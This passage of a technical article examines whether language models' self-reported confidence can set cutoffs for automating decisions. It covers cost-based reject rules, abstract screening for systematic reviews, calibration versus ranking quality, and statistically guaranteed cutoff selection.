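This is known as Chow's rule. Chow (1957), working on machines that read characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. The better-known statement is in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which each kind of mistake can have its own loss. The classifier chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss and accepts it if that loss is below the loss for rejecting the case.

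*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires knowing only which side of the cutoff the probability falls on, not its exact value. If the cutoff is 0.8, the software does the same thing whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. How much an error in the probability matters depends on where the cutoff lies. With a cutoff of 0.98, if a model overstates its chances by three percentage points, the software would wrongly accept decisions whose true probability is 0.96, because the model would report 0.99. A model that writes only multiples of five could pass this cutoff only by writing 100%.

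Calibration error limits the extra loss from acting on the reported number, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, when losses lie between 0 and 1, acting directly on the reported number adds at most the ECE to the average loss, compared with the best possible rule based on that number. In the example with costs of 100 and 2, the limit becomes 100 times the ECE per case. An ECE of 0.08 therefore guarantees only that the extra cost is at most 8 per case, while having people review everything would cost 2 per case. To guarantee an extra cost below 2, the ECE would have to be under 0.02.

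### Separate cutoffs for inclusions and exclusions

Because wrong exclusions do more harm than wrong inclusions, suppose that a wrong exclusion costs 100, a wrong inclusion 5, and a person's check of an abstract 2, as before. Then:

- accept an exclusion without review if its probability of being right is above 1 − 2/100 = 0.98;
- accept an inclusion without review if its probability of being right is above 1 − 2/5 = 0.60.

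With a single cutoff of 0.98, people would recheck many inclusions that could go straight to full-text reading at a lower expected cost. With a single cutoff of 0.60, the software would accept exclusions with an expected cost of up to 40, even though checking one costs only 2. If a wrong inclusion cost less than checking an abstract, no inclusion would need a check at this stage. In content moderation, one cutoff is also unlikely to suit both removing posts and clearing them.

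*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) gives a different argument for separate cutoffs, which applies even when all mistakes are equally serious. When the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, a separate cutoff for each class can give a better trade-off between errors and rejections than Chow's single cutoff. Language models may well be overconfident about inclusions and underconfident about exclusions, or the reverse, so a team should check the two kinds of decision separately.

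Some teams will find it hard to quantify the harm of a missed study. Franc and colleagues describe an alternative: set a maximum error rate among accepted decisions, then accept as many decisions as possible. They prove that the best solution is still a threshold on each case's expected loss. However, this limit does not cap the share of relevant studies missed.

### When relevant studies are rare

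Suppose 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant. The model excludes 9,800 abstracts, each with a confidence of 0.98, and 40 of those are relevant. The model is right about 9,760 of the 9,800, or 99.6%, so its reported confidence was slightly too low, but the review still loses 40% of the relevant studies.

The share of relevant studies lost is

(share of records excluded × error rate among exclusions) / prevalence,

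which is 0.98 × 0.0041 / 0.01 = 0.40. Dividing by a prevalence of 1% multiplies even a tiny error rate by a hundred. To lose no more than 5% of the relevant studies, the model could make at most five mistakes in 9,800 exclusions, so 99.95% of them would have to be right. A confidence with two decimal places cannot even express that number. Recalibration, which converts reported confidence into an estimated probability, would change 0.98 to 0.996 here, and the 40 studies would still be missing.

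With the costs used above, the cost rule favours accepting these exclusions, because the 40 missed studies cost 4,000 and having people read all 9,800 abstracts would cost 19,600. But the cost assigned to a missed study is too low for most reviews. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) cites an average of 30 seconds for an experienced reviewer to screen an abstract. If screening an abstract costs 2 and takes 30 seconds, a cost of 100 values a missed study at 25 minutes of a reviewer's time. Reading all the exclusions would take about 82 hours and recover 40 studies, or roughly one every two hours. A team that considers a relevant study worth more than two hours of work should read them all, unless a better signal can identify which ones to read.

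### OLIVER: eight models on two reviews

Godhwani and Benrimoh built OLIVER, an open-source program for screening abstracts, and tested language models' reported confidence on two psychiatric reviews that people had already screened. The first review concerned social factors in studies that monitor mental health with phones and wearable devices. Its human reviewers sent 191 of 821 abstracts to full-text reading and included 63. The second asked how many patients have early symptoms before a psychosis begins. Its reviewers sent 659 of 7,741 abstracts to full-text reading and included 71.

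Under the prompt, the model had to go through every criterion in order and include a record only if it met all the inclusion criteria and none of the exclusion criteria. It then wrote its decision on one line and a confidence between 0 and 1 on another. In the table, sensitivity and accuracy are measured against the studies finally included. The first ECE figure in each pair is measured against the records that passed to full-text reading, and the second against the finally included studies.

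| Model | Review 1: sensitivity | Review 1: accuracy | Review 1: ECE | Review 2: sensitivity | Review 2: accuracy | Review 2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 79% | 0.51 / 0.67 | 46% | 82% | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 89% | 0.08 / 0.40 | 52% | 97% | 0.06 / 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 80% | 0.19 / 0.53 | 80% | 91% | 0.16 / 0.48 |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% | 68% | 0.25 / 0.53 | 14% | 95% | 0.35 / 0.55 |
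| Claude Sonnet | 52% | 91% | 0.05 / 0.38 | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku | 86% | 68% | 0.45 / 0.69 | 34% | 95% | 0.35 / 0.70 |
| Gemini Flash | 98% | 78% | 0.28 / 0.51 | 21% | 99% | 0.15 / 0.47 |
| Grok-4-fast | 92% | 88% | 0.18 / 0.40 | 44% | 97% | 0.23 / 0.58 |

The paper has no second-review results for Claude Sonnet. It gives GPT-5-nano's second-review sensitivity as 44% in the text but 14% in the table.

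Accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity in both reviews. In the first, Claude Sonnet was the most accurate model but missed almost half of the included studies, while GPT-5-mini found them all but misclassified one record in five. In the second, Gemini Flash was right 98.6% of the time but found only 15 of the 71 studies, and a program that excluded every record would have been right 99.1% of the time. When Godhwani and Benrimoh reorganised the prompt to encourage inclusion, Grok-4-fast found 60 of the 71 studies instead of 31, but its wrong inclusions rose from 159 to 1,896.

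Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 were the best-calibrated models on the first review by the full-text standard, but they also passed the fewest records. Claude Sonnet had an ECE of 0.05 but a sensitivity of only 52%, so a team that chose it for its calibration alone would have missed 30 of the 63 studies.

### Why GPT-5's calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.40

Part of the apparent collapse in calibration between GPT-5's two ECE figures is a real effect of changing the standard of correctness. GPT-5 included 139 records of the first review. Of these inclusions, 109 (78%) were right by the full-text standard, but only 57 (41%) were right by the final standard. Its 682 exclusions changed in the opposite direction, from 88% right to 99%. The same "include" at 0.8 would therefore be roughly calibrated by the full-text standard and far too confident by the final one.

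But the change of standard cannot explain the whole rise in ECE. The two standards disagree on only 128 of the 821 records, the ones that people read in full and then rejected. Changing the correct answer for one record changes the ECE by at most 1/821, so 128 changes can raise it by at most 0.16, from 0.08 to about 0.24. In the second review, the standards disagree on 588 of 7,741 records, which could raise the ECE by at most 0.08, but GPT-5's ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.43.

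Something else must have differed between the two calculations, such as the formula, the bins or the confidence values. Godhwani and Benrimoh do not give their ECE formula. They also do not say whether they compared confidence with the correctness of the decision or first converted it into a probability of inclusion, which would turn an "exclude" at 0.95 into 0.05. If an analyst forgot this conversion and treated 0.95 as the probability of inclusion, every confident and correct exclusion would count as a large error. It is unknown whether that happened here. The sensitivity figures and the counts of right and wrong decisions do not depend on the ECE formula, so they are the more reliable part of the study.

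### Two models instead of one

OLIVER can also have a second model, the critic, re-examine each abstract after seeing the first model's decision and confidence. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested three ways of combining the decisions: include a record if either model does, include it only if both do, or let the critic overrule the first model's inclusions. In every case they averaged the two confidence numbers.

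Grok-4-fast with GPT-5-nano as its critic had a lower ECE against final inclusion than either model alone on both reviews. The pair's ECE was 0.23 to 0.27 on the first review, compared with 0.40 and 0.53 for the two models alone, and 0.14 to 0.19 on the second, compared with 0.58 and 0.55. Sensitivity was 95 to 100% on the first review but only 31 to 44% on the second. Against full-text inclusion on the first review, the pair's ECE was 0.10 to 0.12, which was lower than that of either model alone but higher than GPT-5's 0.08.

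Godhwani and Benrimoh conclude that pairing makes confidence much more reliable, citing the low Brier scores, which were 0.03 to 0.05 for this pair on the second review. But the pair did worse than a constant forecast, a comparison Brier himself used. Only 0.9% of the records in that review were finally included, so a program that wrote "exclude" with a confidence of 0.99 for every record, without reading any of them, would have had a better Brier score of about 0.009. Where relevant studies are this rare, a low Brier score mostly reflects how easy it is to be right about the irrelevant ones.

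Results from a second pair, with GPT-5-mini first and Grok-4-fast as the critic, cast doubt on the comparison between single models and pairs. GPT-5-mini alone found 57 of the 71 studies in the second review, but the pair found only 39 when the program included every record that either model included. If GPT-5-mini had made the same decisions both times, the pair would have found at least 57, so either its decisions changed between runs or the counts contain an error. Pairing may therefore not explain all of the difference.

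The same pair's miss rate differed greatly between reference groups. It missed 30 of the 55 included studies that were behind a paywall but only 2 of the 16 that were open access. Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that the models may have seen the open-access papers in training. They also note that the studies in the second review were older and had shorter abstracts. Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure for the review would hide this difference, even though a team could easily tell the two groups apart.

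They advise against relying on a single model's reported confidence. They recommend that a person screen every abstract, with a pair of models as the second screener, and that a human "include" normally take precedence over a model's "exclude". This would halve the human work of double screening, but a person would still screen every abstract, whatever confidence the models reported.

### Lost evidence and the missing price

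Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, found the same gap between accuracy and sensitivity across a wider set of studies. They use "lost evidence" to mean the share of relevant studies that a model misses (1 minus sensitivity). In one set of published results, 18 models screened studies for three biomedical reviews, and in 46 of the 54 combinations the model missed more than half of the relevant studies. On one review, Gemma 7B was 96.2% accurate but found none of the 172 relevant studies. Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of them but was less accurate, at 91.8%.

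Their most striking example is a software-engineering review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant.

| Model | Accuracy | Relevant studies missed | Wrong inclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 326 (63.3%) | 213 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 226 (43.9%) | 331 |
| GPT-4o | 81.7% | 30 (5.8%) | 1,743 |

GPT-4o missed 296 fewer studies than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but wrongly included 1,530 more records. It is therefore the better choice if missing a study is more than about five times as bad as wrongly including a record. Few reviewers would consider a missed study less serious than that, but someone who compared only accuracy would have chosen Claude.

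Researchers seldom state how much weight they give to a missed study. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Five claimed to measure how much work the models saved, but none of the five accounted for missed studies in the calculation. By that method, a model that excludes everything would save the most work. Only seven of the 29 papers reported the full counts of right and wrong inclusions and exclusions, so for most of the others, readers cannot account for missed studies themselves.

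As a remedy, Madeyski and colleagues propose a score based on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how strongly a model's decisions correlate with the correct ones and is zero for random guessing. Their version gives each relevant study ten times the weight of an irrelevant one. In the example above, GPT-4o ranks first on the weighted score, but GPT-4.1 mini scores higher than it on the unweighted one. The weighted score also gives credit for correct exclusions, so in another of their examples it is clearly higher for a setting whose mistakes add up to slightly more at the same ten-to-one ratio. A team that has decided how much weight each kind of mistake deserves can add up its weighted mistakes instead.

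The weight given to a wrong exclusion relative to a wrong inclusion remains the weak point. Madeyski and colleagues say they have no independent rationale for ten to one, and they suggest asking the people who commission a review. One of the papers they examined used thirty to one. If checking an abstract counts as much as one wrong inclusion, the cost rule gives exclusion cutoffs of 0.90 for ten to one and 0.97 for thirty to one. An exclusion with a true probability of 0.93 of being right would pass without review under the first cutoff but go to a person under the second.

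## The reported number read as a ranking of cases

Chow's rule works only if the reported number is close to a true probability. Even if it isn't, confidence can still help a team choose which decisions to check, as long as decisions at 0.97 are right more often than decisions at 0.93. The team could check a sample, count the mistakes above each possible cutoff and use the results to choose one, without treating 0.97 as a 97% chance of being right.

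### Two models with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical models each decide 1,000 cases and get 900 right. The first reports 0.90 confidence for every case. The second reports 0.99 for 800 cases, of which it gets 776 right (97%), and 0.95 for the other 200, of which it gets 124 right (62%).

The first model is perfectly calibrated, while the second has an ECE of 0.082 because its reported confidence of 0.95 is far too high. But a cutoff of 0.97 works well for the second model. It accepts 800 cases with 24 mistakes, which lowers the error rate among accepted cases from 10% to 3%, and refers the other 200 cases, with 76 mistakes, to people. With the first model, a cutoff can only accept every case or refer every case.

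The second model's confidence has better discrimination. If c₊ and c₋ are the confidences of a randomly chosen right decision and a randomly chosen wrong one, then

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

The first model's AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The second model's AUROC is 0.81 because the right decision has the higher confidence in 65.5% of pairs and the two confidences are equal in 31.2%.

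Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a real case much like the first model. They tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, mostly on questions about a given passage. Its reported confidence had an ECE of 0.07, but its AUROC was close to 0.5, and it took eight distinct values over 10,705 answers. A cutoff of 0.5 accepted almost everything and raised accuracy from 80% to 82%. They also used graded answers to train a probe on the model's activations. The probe's ECE was higher, at 0.22, but the same cutoff accepted about 65% of answers, and 95% of those were right.

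The two signals had nearly the same Brier score, 0.15 for reported confidence and 0.16 for the probe. The score is the sum of a calibration error and a term that depends only on overall accuracy, minus a term called resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence values. The probe had five times the resolution of reported confidence, but its poor calibration cancelled out the advantage.

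### The curve of accepted error rate against coverage

Each cutoff gives a coverage and an error rate among accepted cases. Plotting these pairs for all cutoffs produces the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats as the full performance profile of a selective classifier. The curve for the second model above includes a 10% error rate at full coverage and a 3% error rate at 80% coverage.

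A perfect ranking would place all 900 right decisions ahead of the 100 wrong ones, so the error rate would be zero up to 90% coverage. For a model with overall accuracy a, the best possible accuracy among accepted cases is 1 when coverage is at most a, and a divided by coverage when it is higher. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. At 80% coverage, the second model's gap is three percentage points.

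Models with the same AUROC can have very different curves. A third model might also get 900 of 1,000 cases right but report 0.99 for only 600 cases, 4 of them wrong, and 0.95 for the other 400, 96 of them wrong. Its AUROC is 0.81, the same as the second model's. With a cutoff of 0.97, the error rate among accepted cases is 0.7%, but people have to read 400 cases instead of 200. Only the third model meets a 1% limit on errors, but a team that can read no more than 200 cases has to use the second.

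Summarising the curve by its area has a similar drawback. The area averages the error rate among accepted cases over all levels of coverage, and it gives great weight to confident mistakes because a single mistake among the first few accepted cases makes the rate very high. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes averaging accepted mistakes as a share of all cases instead. To choose a cutoff, though, a team mainly needs the part of the curve that it could use in practice.

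AUROC also combines wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. In the earlier example of 10,000 abstracts, the model excluded 9,800 with a confidence of 0.98 and missed 40 relevant studies. If it included the other 200 with a confidence of 0.80, and 140 of those inclusions were wrong, AUROC would be high, at 0.89. But a cutoff of 0.90 would send only the inclusions for human review, and all 40 missed studies would stay excluded. A review team should therefore calculate AUROC separately for exclusions, where it is only 0.5 in this example.

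### Why recalibration leaves the curve unchanged

Recalibration can correct the second model's numbers by turning 0.99 into 0.97 and 0.95 into 0.62. It cannot improve the choice of cases to refer, as long as the recalibration function g is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher raw confidence always gives a higher recalibrated one. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any cutoff t on the raw scale. Because g is strictly increasing, c(x) ≥ t exactly when g(c(x)) ≥ g(t). The cutoff g(t) on the new scale therefore accepts the same cases.
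2. Take any cutoff s on the new scale that accepts at least one case, and let c* be the lowest raw confidence among the accepted cases. Every case with a raw confidence of c* or more has a new value of at least g(c*), which is at least s, so the cutoff accepts it. It accepts no case below c*, by the definition of c*. The raw cutoff c* therefore accepts the same cases. (If s accepts nothing, so does any raw cutoff above the highest confidence.)
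3. Coverage and accepted error rate depend only on which cases the rule accepts. Both scales therefore offer exactly the same pairs.

AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on which of two confidences is higher.

Some recalibration methods are not strictly increasing, so they can reduce the number of available cutoffs. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a step function that never decreases but can have flat stretches, where different raw values get the same new value. A cutoff on the new values can't separate those cases.

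Recalibration can improve the ranking if it uses information besides the confidence number. In the previous section's example of 1,000 exclusions at a confidence of 0.9, 95% of the 800 records with abstracts were right, compared with 70% of the 200 that had only a title. Recalibrating each group separately gives confidences of 0.95 and 0.70. A cutoff between these values accepts only the records with abstracts, at an error rate of 5%, whereas a cutoff on the original number accepts either all 1,000, at an error rate of 10%, or none. Rabanser and Papernot found the same distinction with image classifiers. Rescaling a single network's confidence improved its calibration but hardly changed the gap, while averaging five separately trained networks reordered the cases and reduced the gap.

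### Eleven open models on two question sets

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves the result about recalibration and tests how well reported confidence ranks answers. The study covers eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are based on common misconceptions. The models gave their confidence as a whole number, which Shen divided by 100. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit the recalibration and tested it on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

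Shen first had to shuffle the options in TruthfulQA because the correct one came first in every question, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score. After the shuffle, that strategy scored 24.8%.

The table shows some of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The recalibration is Platt scaling, which fits a strictly increasing curve in every case here.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Recalibrated ECE | AUROC |
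|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma3-12B | ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Gemma3-12B | TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.640 |
| Llama3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Recalibration almost eliminated the smallest Gemma model's calibration error, but its confidence still ranked answers little better than chance. Gemma3-12B is more likely to mislead a buyer, because it was accurate on the science questions and reasonably well calibrated even before correction. But its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509, so it was almost no help in finding the 10.8% of answers that were wrong. On TruthfulQA, the same model was less accurate, but its confidence ranked answers better.

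The highest AUROC of all 22 combinations was 0.655 and the lowest was 0.468. The median reported confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their reported confidence, which barely changed with size. Their better calibration therefore didn't mean that their reported confidence was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

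Platt scaling kept different confidence values different, as the proof requires. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct values from 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst instances, only one value remained, so no cutoff could separate the cases.

### Larger models

Shen's low scores come from small models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, most of them larger, on exam questions, school mathematics and TruthfulQA. Average AUROC ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested newer models as agents answering questions about land change from satellite images. The table gives results for some of them, counting only runs that produced an answer.

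| Model | AUROC | Runs with confidence of at least 0.9 | Right among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5's reported confidence ranked its answers most accurately, but a cutoff of 0.9 would send 95% of them to people for review. The same cutoff would accept 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers, including many wrong ones. A team that switched between the two models without changing the cutoff would greatly change how many answers people have to review.

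A more capable model doesn't always rank its answers better. In a small medical reasoning test with 108 answers per model, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano and only 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC was undefined.

On some tasks, even recent models' reported confidence is almost useless for ranking cases. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to judge which answer came from a teenager. The correlation between confidence and correctness was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), which tended to be more confident when it was wrong. In Dai and Wang's tests, the same Gemini model had an AUROC of 0.79. An AUROC from general knowledge questions is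 therefore weak evidence of how well a model's confidence will rank abstracts or job applications.

### A few round numbers

Even a good ranking is hard to use if many cases share the same confidence, because a cutoff has to accept or refer all of them together. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review texts as positive or negative. The reported confidence took only eight distinct values and was exactly 95% for more than half of the answers.

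With one cutoff, people would read 23.6% of the texts and the accepted decisions would be 97.9% accurate. With the next cutoff up, people would read 39.7% and accuracy would be 98.7%. A team that wants 98% accuracy would just miss it with the first cutoff and have to use the second, so people would read another 140 texts to remove about 7 of the 14 remaining mistakes. The cutoff after that would also refer every text with a reported confidence of 95%, and people would read about nine in ten texts.

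Other models' reported confidence clusters in the same way. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested 25 combinations of nine models and three datasets. Reported confidence had between 1 and 13 levels at which to place a cutoff. GPT-5-nano had a single level on all three datasets. Recalibration can't separate cases that share a confidence number, because a function of that number alone gives them all the same value.

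### Why straight lines between cutoffs mislead

Clustering also distorts comparisons between confidence signals. Researchers often summarise a signal by the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases referred to people. By convention, the curve reaches 100% accuracy when people read every case. If the evaluation software joins the available points with straight lines, the signal gets credit for cutoffs that don't exist.

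The model that always writes 0.90 shows the problem most clearly. Its curve has only two points, 90% accuracy with nothing referred and 100% with everything referred. No cutoff refers half the cases, and if the team chose half at random, the expected accuracy on the rest would still be 90%. Reading accuracy off the straight line between the two points would wrongly give 95%.

*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives the general formula for random choice among tied cases. Suppose the rule has already accepted b cases with E mistakes, and the next m cases, which share one confidence value, contain e mistakes. If it accepts j of these m cases at random, the expected accepted error rate is

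(E + je/m) / (b + j).

This is generally a curve rather than a straight line. For the group with the highest confidence, b and E are both zero, so the rate is e/m however few cases the rule accepts. Random choice can be a workable option between two existing cutoffs. In the film-review example, it could bring expected accuracy to 98% with about 26% of texts referred, but a person would then read a random selection of the decisions with equal reported confidence.

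Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps rather than straight lines, so that accuracy changes only at cutoffs that exist. This reversed some of their rankings. Across four datasets, self-consistency with four repeated answers had the highest average area of five signals with straight lines (0.808) and the lowest with steps (0.683). Reported confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713, while token probability, which has very few ties, stayed at 0.723. Comparing published scores therefore requires knowing how each study drew its curve.

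### Changing the answer scale

Asking a model to report confidence on a finer scale doesn't necessarily produce finer distinctions. When Dai and Wang asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values covered 78 to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

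Dai and Wang then varied the scale. When they raised its lower end to 60, the models' answers stayed close to the top instead of spreading over the new range. Scales with unusual limits only partly reduced the tendency to answer in round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, about 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

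The paper recommends a confidence scale from 0 to 20. It compares scales by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio meant to show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after allowing for task difficulty. For GPT-5.2, the ratio rose from 0.92 on the 0–100 scale to 0.95 on the 0–20 scale, and for Llama 4 Maverick it rose from 0.82 to 0.89. The shortest scale, from 0 to 5, did worst for every model.

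The measure may explain part of the difference, because it counts confidence as high only when the rescaled value is above 0.9 or 0.95. On scales from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, only the top number qualifies. The Amazon study compared 0–100 with 0–9 and found almost no difference in the area under the stepped curve (0.713 and 0.716 for Qwen3-32B), although the shorter scale increased clustering. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but the evidence doesn't justify adopting it without testing it on the team's own cases.

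The way a model is asked for its confidence can change which cases rank highest, as well as how many different values it uses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence in three formats. No pair of formats reached the preregistered correlation threshold of 0.60, and one pair had a slightly negative correlation (−0.07).

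### A scoring cascade at Khan Academy

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested reported confidence on 2,100 decisions about whether students had shown an understanding of a mathematical idea. Three experts judged each conversation between a student and a chatbot, and the majority verdict counted as correct. A small model also judged each conversation and reported its confidence from 0 to 100. Decisions with confidence below the cutoff went to a larger model from the same company, an arrangement called a cascade.

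For each pair, Burleigh chose the cheapest cutoff that brought the cascade's kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa measures agreement with the experts, corrected for chance. If no cutoff came that close, he chose the one with the highest kappa.

| Small model | AUROC | Distinct values | Sent to large model | Kappa: small alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
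| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude cascade came within the limit while sending only 7% of decisions to the large model, which cut costs by 76%. GPT-5.4 nano used the most distinct values but had weaker discrimination and was underconfident, so its cutoff sent almost half the decisions to the large model. Gemini Flash-Lite wrote nearly the same number every time. Even the highest cutoff Burleigh tried, 0.99, sent only 13% of Gemini's decisions to the large model, and the cascade couldn't reach the target.

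Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal was the bottleneck. The Gemini signal closed about 60% of the gap between the small and the large model, but the team couldn't send just a few more decisions onward to close the rest. Burleigh notes that the data can't separate the effect of weak discrimination from that of too few distinct confidence values, because the model whose confidence ranked cases worst also had the fewest values.

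Discrimination also depended on how clear the cases were. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 when all three experts agreed but 0.620 on the 213 decisions where they disagreed. Its confidence was lower on those 213 decisions, so the score helped identify hard cases but was much less useful for telling which of them the model had got wrong.

### Confident mistakes on a nursing exam

A statistically significant link between confidence and correctness can still be too weak for a useful cutoff. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave four systems 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted 8 or more as high. The table uses their counts to show what a cutoff of 8 would have done.

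| System | Error rate, all answers | Accepted answers | Accepted error rate | Mistakes referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sider Fusion | 36.3% | 222 | 34.2% | 10 of 86 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 232 | 28.9% | 4 of 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 13.5% | 234 | 12.8% | 2 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.8% | 232 | 14.2% | 2 of 35 |

Every system except DeepSeek V3 reported high confidence significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Most of the answers that those three systems rated below 8 were wrong. But they rated so few answers below 8 that a cutoff of 8 would have caught only 16 of their 189 mistakes. A cutoff of 9 or 10 might have caught more, but it would also have rejected any right answers that scored below it.

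Xu and colleagues collected these answers in March 2025, but newer systems still make many confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six laboratories and found that 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Any cutoff below 90 would have accepted nearly all the model's answers, including most of its mistakes.

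## Setting a cutoff from checked cases and what it then guarantees

To choose a cutoff by counting mistakes, a team needs a checked sample of cases from the actual task, with the correct decision known for each. The count can be misleadingly low because a small sample may contain few mistakes by chance, and because a team that compares many cutoffs will tend to pick one whose count is low by chance. Both problems have exact statistical remedies.

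### From a checked sample to a cutoff

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw cases at random from the stream the model will screen, and have people decide each one without seeing the model's decision.
2. Before looking at which decisions were right, fix the tolerated accepted error rate α, the chance δ of approving a bad cutoff (usually 5%), and a list of K candidate cutoffs.
3. For each cutoff, count the accepted cases n and the mistakes k among them.
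4. Compute an upper bound on the true accepted error rate at each cutoff, with confidence 1 − δ/K.
5. Use the lowest cutoff whose bound is at most α. If no cutoff passes, accept nothing.

Reviewers' daily decisions can't replace the sample in the first step, because reviewers see only referred cases and not the mistakes above the cutoff.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that the procedure works. At a fixed cutoff with a true accepted error rate R, each accepted case in the sample is wrong with probability R, independently of the others. The number of mistakes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate U at which k or fewer mistakes would occur with probability exactly δ:

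Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

For one cutoff, the true rate exceeds this bound in at most a share δ of samples. If the team checks K cutoffs and uses δ/K in place of δ for each, the chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most K × δ/K = δ. All the bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the team can choose any cutoff that passes.

Suppose a team checks 400 cases, tolerates an error rate of 5% and considers four cutoffs. Each bound then needs a confidence of 98.75%.

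| Cutoff | Accepted | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 260 | 3 | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 330 | 9 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 380 | 19 | 5.0% | 8.1% |

The team should use a cutoff of 0.95, which accepts 65% of cases. If it had relied on the observed error rates, it would have chosen 0.80, which accepts 95% of cases. The true error rate at that cutoff could plausibly be as high as 8%.

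The correction for trying several cutoffs is easy to leave out. Dong and Shinnou include it in their theorem, but their printed algorithm tries every confidence value in the sample at the uncorrected level, so a programmer who copied it would lose the guarantee. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also compares several cutoffs using single-cutoff bounds, but states that this gives no overall guarantee.

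### How many checked cases a bound needs

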